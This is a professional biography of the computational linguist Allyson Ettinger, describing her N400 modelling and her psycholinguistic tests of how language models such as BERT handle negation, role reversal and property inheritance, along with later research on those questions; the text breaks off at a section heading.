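# Allyson Ettinger: a professional biography

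## Education and doctoral research at Maryland

Allyson Ettinger is a language researcher best known for controlled tests of how much of a sentence's meaning language models capture. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are trained to predict words in text. Her background is in linguistics and the neuroscience of language. She later moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, where she began working on safety tools and on training data for open models.

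### From linguistics to computation

Ettinger earned bachelor's degrees in linguistics and psychology from Brandeis University in 2010. According to her website, before her doctorate she spent a year at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center in China, where she took graduate-level courses in political science, law and cultural studies in Mandarin, and two years doing brain-imaging research with the linguist Alec Marantz at New York University (NYU). *Welcome new graduate students!* (2013), a University of Maryland announcement from that August, lists her as one of six new doctoral students in linguistics. Her website gives no dates for Nanjing or NYU, but it places the NYU years before Maryland, so Nanjing most likely came first, in 2010–11.

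Marantz's laboratory used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active brain cells. Ettinger published a study in 2014 with Marantz and Tal Linzen, who joined her project at the lab, on how a word's internal structure affects listeners' predictions of its next sound. A labmate, Joe Fruchter, showed her a for-loop, the instruction that makes a program repeat a step. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, *Relating Lexical and Syntactic Processes in Language* (2018), Ettinger calls this "the watershed moment that introduced me to programming".

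At Maryland, Ettinger had two advisers from different fields. Colin Phillips is a psycholinguist, who studies how people interpret a sentence as its words arrive. She drew on his field for the puzzles about brain responses that she worked on, and for the practice of matching test sentences so that only one thing varies. Philip Resnik is a computational linguist, and she took from his field the numerical representations of words and sentences that she used and later examined. Ettinger writes that both took her on as "somewhat of an outlier among their advisees" and then oversaw her "dramatic evolution into a computational linguist". Naomi Feldman advised her first modelling project, Hal Daumé III introduced her to computational linguistics and "got me quickly hooked", and Marine Carpuat guided her first independent project in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of engineering that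 deals with human language. Ettinger's website says she changed fields because she became "fascinated by the problem of language processing in machines" and by its possible connection with research on people. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation gave her three years of full support; according to the University of Maryland's *Allyson Ettinger wins NSF Fellowship* (2014), 14,000 people had applied for 2,000 awards.

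In her University of Maryland profile, Ettinger divided her research into a scientific thread and an engineering one. The scientific thread used NLP tools to model how people understand sentences.

### Predicting a brain response from word vectors

Suppose someone reads that a man caught a pass and scored a touchdown, followed by "There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of ..." Given time to fill in the next word, most people write "football". The share of people who choose a word is its cloze probability, which here is high for "football" and about zero for "monopoly". A language model does something comparable by computing how probable each word in its vocabulary is as the next one. As a person reads, electrodes on the scalp pick up an electrical brain response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after each word. It is generally larger when the word fits its context poorly,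 so "monopoly" produces a larger N400 than "football".

The N400 usually grows as cloze probability falls, and Ettinger was interested in the exceptions. Hardly anyone would complete "A robin is not a ..." with "bird", yet "bird" there can fail to produce the large N400 that its low cloze probability predicts. The same goes for "served" in "He forgot which waitress the customer had served", where customer and waitress have swapped their usual roles. In such cases the N400 seems to depend on whether the words are related by topic, and not on the sentence's compositional meaning (the meaning it gets from its words and how they are combined).

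*Modeling N400 amplitude using vector space models of word representation* (Ettinger, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) used a 1999 experiment by Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas as its test case. The experiment's contexts ended in the expected word ("football"), an unexpected word of the same category ("baseball") or an unexpected word of another category ("monopoly"). Both unexpected words had cloze probabilities near zero, so if the N400 depended only on cloze probability, they should have produced equally large responses. They did when the context only weakly suggested an ending, but when it strongly suggested one word, "baseball" produced a smaller N400 than "monopoly". Federmeier and Kutas reasoned that a strong context activates the features of "football" in advance, and that "baseball" benefits because it shares many of them. Their explanation assumes that strong contexts are not themselves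 more closely related to words like "baseball" than weak contexts are.

That assumption can be checked by calculation. Ettinger's team used word2vec, a program that learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word by using the word to predict its neighbours. They trained it on about 2 billion words of web text, with 100 numbers per word; words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. For each of 40 contexts that Federmeier and Kutas had made available, the team picked up to four informative words and averaged their vectors into a context vector C. They then compared C with the vector T of each possible ending, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

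cos(C, T) = (C · T) / (|C| |T|)

A higher value means a closer relation and predicts a smaller N400. The average does not represent negation or who did what to whom. Because the N400 sometimes does not vary with these either, the average was a reasonable candidate for modelling it.

The team tried two rules for picking the informative words. One was to take the four context words most similar to the expected ending, dropping any with a cosine below 0.2. The other was to take the four rarest words, leaving out people's names. They ran each rule with and without extra weight on later words. Under both rules, words of the "baseball" type were closer to the strong contexts than to the weak ones. A strong context might therefore make "baseball" easier to process through words such as "pass" and "touchdown", without readers first predicting "football".

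The authors offered this as a proof of concept, and the results support only that. The simulation produced six averages, and the authors did not claim statistical significance for them. The version that best matched the brain data chose context words by their similarity to the expected ending, which arguably reintroduces part of Federmeier and Kutas's mechanism. Choosing the rarest words instead avoids this problem but fits the data less well. The model also placed expected words closer to strong contexts than to weak ones, but the human N400 did not differ significantly between the two, so the relation between cosine and N400 is probably not linear.

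Later evidence has favoured prediction over similarity. Michaelov and colleagues tried to account for individual N400 responses with cosine similarity, cloze probability, plausibility ratings and surprisal values from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. GPT-3's surprisal values accounted for the responses best. This weakens the case for averaged vectors as a model of the N400. It weakens less the idea that related words make one another easier to process, since GPT-3 also learned its probabilities from how words occur together in text.

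### Looking for composition in sentence vectors

An average of word vectors can help model the N400, but it can't show who chased whom. By the mid-2010s engineers were building neural networks that turned a whole sentence into one vector, hoping to preserve its meaning, but nobody could tell from the numbers whether they had succeeded. Existing tests let systems find right answers from superficial cues. In SICK, a popular dataset of sentence pairs, a system could identify 86.4 per cent of the contradictions just by detecting a negation.

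In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (2016), Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik proposed a more direct check, modelled on how neuroscientists decode patterns of brain activity. Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's internal representations to see what information they contain. A researcher can give the classifier the vector for "the professor helped the student" and have it decide whether the professor did the helping. If it is right about sentences that weren't in its training data, the vector seems to carry the information. The sentences are difficult to choose, because if professors do most of the helping in the test set, the classifier can score well from the word "professor" alone.

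They addressed this by using the same words in the positive and negative examples. A positive example for "professor" as the agent (the doer) of "recommend" was "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended". The negative example swapped "researcher" and "professor". In a small trial with 1,000 training and 500 test sentences, a classifier could tell perfectly from every type of vector whether the word "school" was present. When it had to tell whether the school was acting or acted upon, it scored 48 and 49 per cent with two kinds of averaged word vectors, no better than chance, and 91 per cent with Skip-Thought, a network trained to predict neighbouring sentences. But the trial sentences differed in structure only between active and passive, so a crude reliance on word order could have produced that score. The paper won the workshop's Best Proposal Award, according to *Research*,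 Ettinger's list of publications.

The full test came two years later, when Phillips had joined the group. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) built a program that generates the sentences. A user specifies part of an event, such as a professor helping a student, along with anything the sentences must or must not contain. The program fills the remaining slots with every permitted noun, verb, tense and voice, and fixed rules turn each completed description into exactly one sentence. One event can appear as a plain active sentence, as a passive, or inside a relative clause, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". Each sentence's description already records who did what, so no human annotator has to label it. The words to be tested came from a list of only 14 nouns and verbs. All the nouns named people and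 could be used with any of the verbs, so plausibility did not reveal who was helping whom.

The classifier then performed two tasks that tested for meaning. In the first, it used a noun, a verb and a sentence vector to determine whether the noun was the agent of the verb. In the second, it used a verb and a sentence vector to determine whether the verb was negated. For example, in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "helping" is negated and "sleeping" is not. The adverbs are included so that "not" does not always appear next to the verb it negates.

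The team also reserved some noun–verb pairs for the test sentences, so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising pairs, and did the same with some adverbs for the negation question. To check for other shortcuts, they replaced the sentence vectors, and then the codes for the tested words, with random numbers, and confirmed that accuracy fell to chance.

The most instructive check used averaged word vectors. An average cannot preserve word order, yet Yossi Adi and colleagues had reported in 2016 that averaged vectors reached 70 per cent accuracy on a question about order. That score can only have come from general patterns in English, such as which words tend to come early. Ettinger's team therefore took any above-chance score from the average on an order-dependent question as a sign that their sentences contained other clues to the answer. Each question had 4,000 training and 1,000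 test items, and chance was 50 per cent. The accuracies were as follows.

| Sentence vectors | Are both words present? | Does the noun come first? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder (rebuilds a garbled sentence) | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
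| Skip-Thought, reading both ways | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The check revealed little bias. Ettinger and her co-authors attributed the 55 per cent for order to a slight bias from using only noun–verb pairs. In the agent column, the most important one, no network scored above 64 per cent. InferSent was at chance, although its developers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that many researchers expected to teach composition. Skip-Thought had scored 91 per cent in the 2016 trial. Part of the drop must come from the more varied sentence structures, but the later task was also harder because the classifier had to handle changing nouns and verbs, not just "school".

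The high scores for negation are less impressive than they look. A network that attaches "not" to whichever verb comes next will usually be right, however many adverbs intervene, and the team suspected that the encoders were doing this. The Skip-Thought version that also reads backwards reaches the verb before the "not", which may be why it did worse. The team used a simple classifier, with a single hidden layer, because they wanted to know what information was easily available in the vectors. A more powerful classifier might have raised the low agent scores, but it would then have been unclear whether the vectors contained the answer or the classifier had worked it out from other information. These encoders are now obsolete, and Ettinger soon ran similar tests on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

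Between the two probing papers, Ettinger helped to organise a workshop that invited other teams to join the search for weaknesses. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which "builders" entered systems that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and "breakers" wrote minimal pairs to defeat them. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in only one respect, so a difference in a system's response can be traced to it. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping the system would take "mad" for a complaint. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, and between 24 and 29 per cent of the pairs broke each system. These percentages are rough because, as the organisers acknowledged, some of the breakers' labels were questionable and some of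 their pairs were far from minimal.

### The dissertation

Ettinger completed her doctorate in 2018. Her dissertation, subtitled *Bridging Research in Humans and Machines*, aims to connect the two areas through a distinction between lexical processes, which depend on individual words and their associations, and syntactic processes, which use the structure of the sentence. The part on people includes the N400 simulation, and the part on machines includes the sentence-vector tests.

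The chapters in between return to sentences with swapped roles, like the one about the waitress and the customer. Ettinger rebuilt a neural network model of the N400 that Harm Brouwer and colleagues had published in 2017, and examined how its results changed with its training data. She then considered why swapping the roles left the N400 unchanged in some experiments but changed it in others, which gave readers more time or used differently constructed sentences. One of the experiments was by Lara Ehrenhofer, who had entered the Maryland programme in the same year as Ettinger. Ettinger simulated the conflicting results under four hypotheses, some relying on word similarity alone and others combining it with cloze probability. She also sketched an architecture in which associations between words act quickly and automatically, while syntax and knowledge of the world act in parallel but more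 slowly. She returned to the problem in Chicago, where she built a later model of the N400 with a student.

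## Chicago appointments and the tests of BERT

Ettinger's first job after her doctorate was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a philanthropically funded institute for research and graduate teaching in computer science. She became Research Assistant Professor there in August 2018, according to the University of Maryland's *Allyson starts research position in Chicago* (2018). According to her website, she spent a year at TTIC and then four years on the faculty of the University of Chicago, so she held the university post from roughly 2019 to 2023. Her best-known paper lists only the Department of Linguistics as her affiliation, but the website of the UChicago CompLing Lab, the research group she ran, lists her as Assistant Professor in both Linguistics and Computer Science.

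Ettinger worked with Shubham Toshniwal, Sam Wiseman, Karen Livescu and Kevin Gimpel on tracking people and things through long documents. A novel may introduce a character by name, call her "the doctor" a page later and "she" for the rest of the chapter. A program has to work out that these all refer to one person, a task linguists call coreference resolution. Comparing every mention with every earlier one takes a lot of computation in a long text. The group used memory-augmented neural networks, which read the text in order and keep a record of each entity that they update when it comes up again. Ettinger lists two conference papers from 2020, one on tracking entities with these networks and one on coreference in long documents.

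### Turning brain experiments into tests

By 2019 many engineers were adapting BERT, which Google had trained on large amounts of text, to particular tasks. The adapted versions performed very well, but it was unclear what the original training had taught BERT about language. In *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020), she examined this with psycholinguistic diagnostics, which are controlled tests built from sentences that researchers had designed for experiments on people. BERT learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so it can fill a gap in a sentence much as a person does in a cloze test. Ettinger therefore didn't have to train a separate classifier, as she had done for her doctoral tests of sentence vectors.

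Ettinger chose three experiments in which cloze answers and the N400 disagree. People filling a gap usually have as long as they like and can use everything in the sentence, so she treated their answers as the best available standard for a good prediction. The N400 comes too early to reflect all of that information, and in each experiment it was largely or partly insensitive to a distinction that showed up in the cloze answers. She expected such distinctions to be hard for any model that used only some of the information in the sentence. Her tests were not meant to show whether BERT processes language as a brain does, and a model that reproduced the N400 pattern would have done badly on them.

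The commonsense test reuses the Federmeier and Kutas experiment that she had simulated with word vectors in Maryland. In one item, a man can't get a red colour off his face after a woman kissed him, and he asks her "to stop wearing that ...". People expect "lipstick". "Mascara" is an unexpected word from the same category, and "bracelet" is one from a different category. To choose correctly, a model has to infer from the first sentence what left the mark.

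Ettinger based her role-reversal test on a 2016 experiment by Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues, including her adviser Colin Phillips. One sentence in the experiment is "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served", and a paired sentence swaps "customer" and "waitress". Reversing the nouns lowers the cloze probability of a verb such as "served" by 0.233 on average but hardly changes the N400.

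The negation test uses the sentences about robins, which come from a 1983 study by Ira Fischler and colleagues. In that study, the N400 was smaller for "bird" than for "tree", with or without "not" in the sentence. Because almost anything could truthfully complete the negative sentence, Ettinger judged its endings by truth rather than cloze probability.

She scored the models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of contexts in which the expected word is among the model's *k* most probable words, with *k* set to 1 or 5. For the commonsense and role-reversal tests, the expected word is the one that people most often chose. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which the model gives the better option a higher probability. Writing P(*w* | *c*) for the probability of word *w* in context *c*, the model passes the three example items if:

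- P(lipstick | kiss story) is greater than both P(mascara | kiss story) and P(bracelet | kiss story);
- P(served | which customer the waitress had) > P(served | which waitress the customer had);
- P(tree | A robin is not a) > P(bird | A robin is not a).

On the first two tests she also counted only cases where the difference was more than 0.01. This threshold is lenient, since the average human difference was about 0.74 for the commonsense items and 0.233 for the role reversals.

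The journal version of Ettinger's *What BERT is not*, published in February 2020, calls its tests CPRAG-102, ROLE-88 and NEG-136. The 2019 preprint has the same results but calls two of the tests CPRAG-34 and NEG-88. The commonsense test, CPRAG, stayed the same size, because 34 contexts with three endings each make 102 items. Ettinger dropped contexts whose expected word BERT could not produce as a single unit, and she put a full stop after the gap so that BERT would predict one final word rather than the start of a phrase.

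### What BERT predicted

Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The table gives percentages.

| Test | Model | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top five | Better option more probable | More probable by over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | BERT-base | 23.5 | 52.9 | 73.5 | 44.1 |
| Commonsense | BERT-large | 35.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
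| Role reversal | BERT-base | 14.8 | 27.3 | 75.0 | 31.8 |
| Role reversal | BERT-large | 13.6 | 37.5 | 86.4 | 43.2 |
| Affirmative ("is a") | BERT-base | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | all but one item |
| Affirmative ("is a") | BERT-large | 44.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative ("is not a") | BERT-base | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Negative ("is not a") | BERT-large | – | – | 0 | 0 |

On the commonsense test, both models had the expected word in their top five about half the time. To test how much this depended on understanding the story, Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence and averaged the results over 100 random runs. Top-five accuracy fell from 52.9 per cent to 36.1 for BERT-base and 39.2 for BERT-large. Cutting the second sentence down to its last two words had a similar effect, and doing both lowered accuracy to about 22 per cent for BERT-base and 21 for BERT-large. So BERT did use word order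 and distant context, but it could also get some answers from single words, such as "touchdown" for "football" or "checkmate" for "chess". Without such a clue, it often failed. When a man who wanted to cut lumber asked to borrow something from his neighbour, BERT-large's top five were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which one might borrow but not use to cut wood.

The role-reversal test separated the two models more clearly. Ettinger replaced one of the two nouns with a generic word ("one" or "other") to see whether a model relied on both. BERT-base's top-five accuracy hardly changed when she replaced the object and fell by less than five points when she replaced the subject. BERT-large's fell from 37.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent without the object and 21.6 per cent without the subject. In a sentence about a bear and a girl, BERT-base predicted "killed" and "bitten" whichever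 of them was acting, but BERT-large predicted such verbs only when the bear was acting.

Yet both models ranked "served" first even after "which waitress the customer had", though with a much lower probability than when the nouns were in the correct order (0.6 lower for BERT-large). Ettinger concluded that BERT registers the order of the nouns but is weak on what customers typically do to waitresses. Accuracy was low partly because people don't agree strongly on the verb either. But even in the contexts where people agreed most, BERT-large had the verb they chose most often in its top five only 52.9 per cent of the time.

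In the negation test, both models always made the true ending more probable than the false one in affirmative sentences such as "A robin is a ...", but never in negative sentences such as "A robin is not a ...". BERT-large's top predictions for the negative robin sentence were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

Ettinger then tested BERT on sentences from a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, which included negative statements that people might say and others that they probably wouldn't. On natural ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", BERT-base gave the true ending the higher probability 87.5 per cent of the time and BERT-large 100 per cent. On less natural ones, such as a claim that vitamins and proteins are not very bad, both models again scored zero. There were only eight natural negative sentences, and some of the predictions were contradictory.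 For a fast-food dinner on a first date, BERT-large's two most probable words were "good" and "nice" after both "is very" and "isn't very".

Ettinger suspected that BERT did better on the natural sentences because similar statements are more common in its training text. A model trained to predict words will use whatever cues predict them best, and "not" is usually a weak cue to the next word. If she was right, the failure comes from training the model to predict words, and a larger model trained the same way could have it too.

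### Objections to the small test sets

The negation result made the paper well known, but it came from 18 negative sentences. Ettinger acknowledged that all her test sets were small because they came from experiments on people. She argued that they were valuable because each item was carefully designed to isolate a particular kind of information. She also argued that conclusions should be conservative, since other wordings might give different results.

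Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, enlarged two of Ettinger's tests. They used GPT-3 to write 750 sentence pairs for negation and 750 for role reversal, discarding bad examples by hand, and made another 770 negation pairs from a template. They then tested 22 models. BERT-large's top-five accuracy on role reversal fell from 37.5 per cent to 21.5. On affirmative sentences like "A robin is a bird", it fell from 100 per cent to 65.1 on the template set and 53.8 on the GPT-3 set. This weakens one of Ettinger's favourable findings, that BERT reliably identifies the category a thing belongs to. But in a sample of the new role-reversal sentences, human annotators produced the listed verb only 10 per cent of the time, so low accuracy there is poor evidence that a model fails to distinguish the roles.

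Shivagunde and colleagues also found that BERT was more sensitive to negation on the larger sets, and suggested that the smaller sets might have skewed earlier findings. But they measured sensitivity differently, as the share of pairs in which adding "not" changed the model's top prediction. BERT-large completes "A robin is a ..." with "bird" and "A robin is not a ..." with "robin". This change counts as sensitivity on their measure, even though the second sentence is false. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict Ettinger's score of zero, which measured whether BERT favoured true endings over false ones.

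They had a stronger case about comparing models. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. For the two best models, it was 0.26 on the original role-reversal set and 0.01 on the negation set. The second figure concerns accuracy on the affirmative sentences only, where several models had scored 100 per cent, leaving little to distinguish them. On the negative sentences, BERT preferred the false ending all 18 times. Random choice between true and false endings would produce that result about once in 260,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation of the failure. But 18 sentences of a single form can't establish how far the failure extends, and the natural sentences had already shown that it wasn't universal.

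### Role reversal after BERT

In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) at Maryland returned to the customer-and-waitress test with all 120 original items. They measured how much more surprising a verb became when the context made it implausible. For GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, swapping the two nouns had less effect than replacing one of them with a different noun, which is the same pattern the N400 shows.

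The models differed from people on sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring", in which a change to the verb makes the meal the eater. People's early brain responses are as insensitive to this error as to swapped nouns, but the models reacted to it more strongly than to anything else. Lee and colleagues inferred that the models were using cues from particular words and word forms, and had no general representation of who does what. All three model families date from 2019 or earlier, so the result may not hold for today's systems.

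There is less evidence on newer models. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of four large language models. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reliably tracked who did what to whom, regardless of syntax. But this information influenced the models' overall representation of a sentence less than it does in people. That is compatible with Ettinger's finding that BERT could tell the two orders apart but made poor use of the difference, although Denning's team studied representations rather than predictions.

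### Negation in current models

Larger models did not at first solve the problem with negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 study by Thinh Truong and colleagues found that larger models of the GPT-3 generation could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training to follow instructions eased this. In the 2026 benchmark, accuracy still differed sharply depending on whether the same content was negated with a prefix or with the word "not".

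Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for the cause inside six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 648 pairs of prompts, such as one about an animal that can fly and one about an animal that cannot, and compared its scores for two possible answers. The models favoured the correct answer in more than 90 per cent of the affirmative prompts but in only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, which is close to chance. BERT scored zero on much the same measure, with different sentences.

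Adding a negation still moved the scores in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the topic, so a model could still answer "bird" for a flightless animal. When they stopped those layers from drawing on the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. These figures are for the starting layer that worked best in each model, so they are somewhat optimistic.

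Newer commercial models make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, then asked them again. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city would be a suitable answer. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40 per cent. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it originally, whereas one would expect the opposite if they were using that answer to work out what to exclude.

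Yoon and colleagues found that the open models whose internals they examined handle negation by weakening the original answer and boosting a favourite alternative. They therefore fail when the original is too strong or is itself the favourite. After extra training that required a bigger correction for more confident answers, one model, Gemma 3 12B, changed 97 per cent of its answers, up from 58 per cent, on the kind of question used in training, and 85 per cent, up from 47 per cent, on other kinds.

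Hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might well take the question for a typo. The researchers had their questions checked for grammar and ambiguity, but they told the checker not to reject one just for being unusual. Ettinger's robin sentences are unusual in the same way, and BERT did much better when the negation was natural. These models may therefore go wrong less often in ordinary use than the high rates of repetition suggest.

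The best models can handle negation perfectly when the task is explicitly about it. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) built logic puzzles from rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Some of the rules form loops, so the answer depends on the formal reading of "not", which the prompt specifies. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main set correctly, while three smaller open models scored between 31 and 74 per cent, depending on the model and the reading. However, in the study by Yoon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 often missed a single "not" in a question with a familiar answer.

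## Studies with students on meaning in models and people

Ettinger did much of her Chicago research with doctoral students. The website of the UChicago CompLing Lab lists ten: six in computer science, two in linguistics, and two at other universities. Kanishka Misra, at Purdue University, had Julia Taylor Rayz and Ettinger as advisers and studied what language models learn about concepts and categories. Jiaxuan Li, at the University of California, Irvine, worked with her on how people understand sentences. Sanghee Kim, one of the two linguistics students, wrote a 2022 paper with Ettinger and Lang Yu on how well models capture the way replies in a dialogue fit what came before. Yu, a Chicago computer scientist, defended a dissertation on compositionality in language models in April 2021, according to Ettinger's website.

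### Phrases that share their words

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that keeps a separate vector for each word and updates it at each layer using the surrounding words. A phrase has no vector of its own, so it is unclear where, if anywhere, the network combines the meanings of the phrase's words. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020), Yu and Ettinger looked for these combined meanings in BERT and four similar models. At every layer, they tried five ways of representing a phrase, such as averaging its words' vectors or taking the last word's vector.

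Their first source was a collection of 3,345 phrase pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, scored 0.724. If a model represents phrases as people understand them, pairs with high ratings should have vectors with a high cosine. With averaged vectors, cosines and ratings agreed well. But phrases that share words usually have similar meanings, so the agreement could have come from the shared words alone.

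Yu and Ettinger therefore kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases had the same two words in opposite orders. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.382, a difference that shared words can't explain. On these pairs the correlation between cosines and ratings dropped sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in sentences from Wikipedia helped a little, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

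Part of this drop was inevitable for averaged vectors, because two words' vectors have the same average in either order unless the network has already adjusted them to reflect the order. The failure is more informative in the later layers, where the network could have made that adjustment.

A paraphrase test avoided odd phrases like "school law". The researchers trained a classifier to decide from two phrases' vectors whether they meant the same thing, and it did very well on 13,050 ordinary pairs. They then gave it 11,770 pairs in which half the words overlapped, whether or not the phrases were paraphrases. "Communication infrastructure", for instance, appeared once with "telecommunications infrastructure" and once with "data infrastructure". Accuracy fell to slightly above chance, which was 50 per cent. When the phrases were given in sentences, it reached about 60 per cent at best.

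This is weaker evidence about composition than it seems. One could solve the infrastructure example without combining anything, by noticing that "communication" is closer to "telecommunications" than to "data". A classifier that scores near chance on such pairs may be failing to use even the meanings of single words. Together, the two tests show that word overlap had inflated the earlier scores, but they don't establish that the models had no compositional meaning anywhere.

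The models did well on a third test, usually placing "horse ran" closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" closer to "dissolve". But the test had only four sets of such phrases, and "horse" is related to "gallop" even without "ran".

Ettinger recognised that she and Yu might have looked at the wrong representations. In her slides for a November 2022 seminar, *"Understanding" and prediction*, she argued that word prediction was the fairest place to look for meaning, because everything these models learn serves that task.

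### Robins, penguins and wugs

With Lalchand Pandia, a doctoral student in the lab, Ettinger had already tested how models completed prompts such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ...". A model can get this right by naming the capital of whichever country it has just read about. When Pandia and Ettinger added that Rowan lives in Indonesia and Daniel lives in Chile, the models made many more mistakes. According to Ettinger's summary, irrelevant words caused the most mistakes when they were related in meaning to the answer and came after the first mention of Sebastian.

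Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, applied the same idea to knowledge about categories. Someone who learns that Luna is a cat can infer that Luna has a tail and can meow. Psychologists call this property inheritance. The team tested it with minimal pairs in three stages:

- *Knowing the property.* "A robin can fly" should be more probable than "A penguin can fly".
- *Passing it on.* "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" should be more probable than the same text with "penguin". "Wug" is a made-up word, so the model can't have memorised the answer.
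- *Ignoring a distraction.* After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", the model should attribute flying to the wug and not to the dax.

In each case the researchers compared the probability of the same closing words after two different beginnings. Let C stand for the two sentences that introduce the wug and the dax in the third stage. A model passes if:

log P(can fly | C + "Therefore, a wug") > log P(can fly | C + "Therefore, a dax")

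The facts came from a study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday things. Such lists have gaps. For example, people had mentioned that an animal can breathe for only 6 of 152 animals. Misra and colleagues used a version with these gaps filled by hand, covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. For each concept with a property, they chose four without it, three similar to the concept in some way and one at random. For the zebra, which has stripes, they chose a horse, a deer, a giraffe and a bat.

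The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Test | Number of pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 49,280 | 68.4 |
| Known concepts, animals only | about 13,800 | 67.1 |
| A wug | about 13,800 | 68.9 |
| A wug, with the distracting sentence first | about 13,800 | 59.2 |
| A wug, with the distracting sentence in between | about 13,800 | 47.2 |

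Even without wugs, the models distinguished concepts only coarsely. They were usually right that a bear breathes and a bottle doesn't, but they were less reliable at picking out a walrus rather than a shark as the mammal. The best model, GPT-J, chose correctly over all four alternatives 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

Some of the right answers in the wug score were accidental rather than the result of inheritance. When a model had made a mistake such as preferring "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", it still got the wug version right 41.3 per cent of the time. Counting only the facts that a model knew did not change the main conclusions.

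The distracting sentence did much more harm when it came just before the conclusion. Accuracy averaged 53.2 per cent across the two orders, barely above chance. Larger models that read from left to right did worst. On facts it had learned, GPT-J scored as much as 26.2 points below chance, so it was favouring the most recently mentioned newcomer rather than guessing. On a small sample, every GPT-3 model tested, including the one with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance when the distracting sentence came just before the conclusion. Other made-up words and a different wording ("is a type of") produced similar results. *COMPS* won a Best Paper Award at the 2023 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

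### Whether examples repair the failure

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen had objected to tests that give a model a sentence without indicating the task. Models learn to imitate text by many people with different beliefs and purposes, so a sentence alone doesn't establish what kind of text should follow. Psychologists give participants instructions and practice items, and Lampinen argued that models need something similar. Misra and colleagues called the criticism valid and acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the same distractions ever mislead people.

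Adding examples creates another problem. If the right answer comes first in every example, a model can learn to pick whatever comes first. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) tested for this in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*. Their examples always put the right answer in the same position, and the test items put it either there or in the other position, where a model that had learned only the position would fail. They tried 12 models with up to six examples, with and without instructions. The animals, properties and made-up words in the test differed from those in the examples.

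On the original sentences, the models began at chance and improved with each added example, until they did about as well as they had on known animals. With instructions but no examples, they stayed at chance. Lampinen was therefore largely right about this test, since the 2022 scores had underestimated what such models could do.

The repair was less reliable when the researchers rephrased the task as a question. After "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla", they asked which one has a flat tail. Several models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, now tended to choose the creature in the same position as the answer in the examples, and sometimes did worse than chance when that position changed. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed above chance. So did all four models given extra training to follow instructions, although one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to choose the first creature mentioned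 even when the answer in every example was the second.

### A model of misreading

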